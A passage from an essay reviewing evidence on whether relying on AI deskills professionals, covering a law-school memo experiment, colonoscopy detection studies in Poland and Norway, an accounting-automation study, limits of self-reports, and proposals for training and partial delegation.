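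The AI group may also have done better because they had better notes, since students could consult their own summaries while they worked on the client's problem. That would also explain why the advantage disappears once the analysis accounts for the quality of the summaries. The multiple-choice stage is a better test of what students had learned, because they had no sources to consult, and the reported finding there is only that AI did no harm. The experiment therefore shows that lawyers can start with AI and still work well without it, but it is weaker evidence that AI improved their reasoning.

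A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Does AI degrade human comprehension and reasoning?* (2026) objected that the control group had too little time to absorb the sources. Schwarcz replied that the sources totaled fewer than 5,000 words and that the control group used an average of 69 of the 75 minutes. He takes this to mean they had enough time, but an average so close to the limit also suggests that many students used all 75.

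The instructions probably matter more than the time limit. The AI group had to read the sources, check the AI's summary against them and ask about anything unclear. Programmers who similarly had AI write code and then asked questions about it also did well. A lawyer who delegates a memo to save time is likely to skip much of that reading.

Schwarcz suspects that fatigue and time pressure made some of the stronger memos worse in the last stage. Part of the decline could also be chance, because a memo that got an unusually high mark partly by luck would tend to get a lower one when graded again, even if the revision changed nothing important.

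The experiment took about three hours. Schwarcz thinks the biggest risk is the long-term effect on lawyers' skills and says there are still no data on it.

### Endoscopists before and after AI

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their four clinics in Poland introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen, and switched it on or off depending on the date. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of examinations in the three months before the software was introduced, and in 22.4 percent of the examinations they did without AI in the three months after.

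The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. But they could not randomly assign doctors or patients to the two periods, so something else may have changed at the same time. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study didn't report how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they inspect the bowel. If doctors had become busier and rushed this step, they would have found fewer growths without losing any skill.

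Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after their use of AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3 percent of examinations before they had AI and 27.2 percent after they stopped using it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The seven less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI, but showed no significant gain or loss afterward.

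The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. In that case, the Polish doctors may simply have looked less carefully on days without AI. The experienced Norwegians may also never have come to rely on the software, since it didn't raise their detection rate.

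These results apply only loosely to agents. The software marks a spot on the screen, but the doctor still steers the camera, looks at the same image and decides what to remove, so she keeps practising nearly the whole examination. An agent that reviews contracts takes over the reading, which removes far more practice and could cause a larger loss of skill. But spotting growths takes constant attention, which may decline sooner than a lawyer's knowledge of contracts.

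Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a study that comes closer to delegation, although it didn't involve AI. Tapani Rinta-Kahila and his colleagues studied accountants who had used an automated accounting system for more than a decade. When the accountants lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Schwarcz expects senior lawyers to lose less skill than juniors because their skills are well established, but the accountants' experience suggests that people can forget even familiar work after years without practice.

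### Why delegators' own reports can't settle it

People who delegate heavily report learning as much as others, and in Anthropic's survey they were more optimistic about the value of their skills. They may be right, particularly if they are learning to direct agents or taking on work they couldn't do before. But a consultant can learn a lot about new subjects while getting worse at building a financial model by hand, and a general question about learning wouldn't measure that decline.

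People find out that they have lost a skill only when they try to use it without help. A lawyer whose agent drafts every memo rarely has to write one herself, and seeing good memos go out under her name can mislead her into thinking she still could.

Self-reports have some value. In the Trio experiment, programmers who worked without AI said they had learned more, and they also scored higher on the quiz. But they answered that question after taking the quiz, which would have shown them how much they knew. Professionals surveyed about AI usually haven't just taken a test.

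Usage records have the same gap, since they show tasks and outputs but not whether people become more capable of working independently (Fan, 2026, *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*). Fan proposes linking the records, with users' consent, to separate skill tests, while experimentally varying whether AI gives answers, hints or feedback. That would show whether people who delegate for months fall behind, which neither a survey nor a one-hour experiment can do.

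### Changes to training

Some teachers and professional bodies have changed how they train people. Schwarcz bans AI for his first-year law students and gives them exams where they physically can't use it. He wants students to learn to use AI in their second and third years, once they can question its answers. He admits he has no empirical evidence for this order. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy has published a curriculum for using AI safely and effectively, which covers problems such as doctors' reluctance to trust the software.

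A rule against AI may not work without enforcement. In an early pilot of the Trio experiment, 35 percent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. After stricter warnings, about 25 percent still did.

Another approach is to change what the AI provides. Anthropic and OpenAI offer learning modes that aim to build the user's understanding. The best measured result comes from a 2025 high school experiment by Bastani and colleagues, which Liu and colleagues cite. Students who practised maths with GPT-4 did worse when they later worked alone. A version designed as a tutor reduced the harm but didn't remove it.

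Law firms may have less reason than schools to protect the time people spend practicing their skills. A firm pays for the hours an associate spends learning, but she may take the skill to a competitor. In what he calls a slightly cynical view, Schwarcz says many firms don't care about their lawyers' long-term development. Training lawyers to use AI may not be enough, since such training didn't prevent Sullivan & Cromwell's false citations.

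Professionals can keep practicing a task and still save most of the time that delegating it would save. Suppose an associate needs four hours to write a memo and one hour to delegate and check it. Five memos take 20 hours by hand and five hours with an agent. If she writes one of the five herself, they take eight hours, so the firm still saves 12 of the possible 15 hours. None of these experiments shows whether one memo in five is enough practice. The firm could find out by planting errors in the agent's memos and checking whether she catches more of them than associates who delegate everything.
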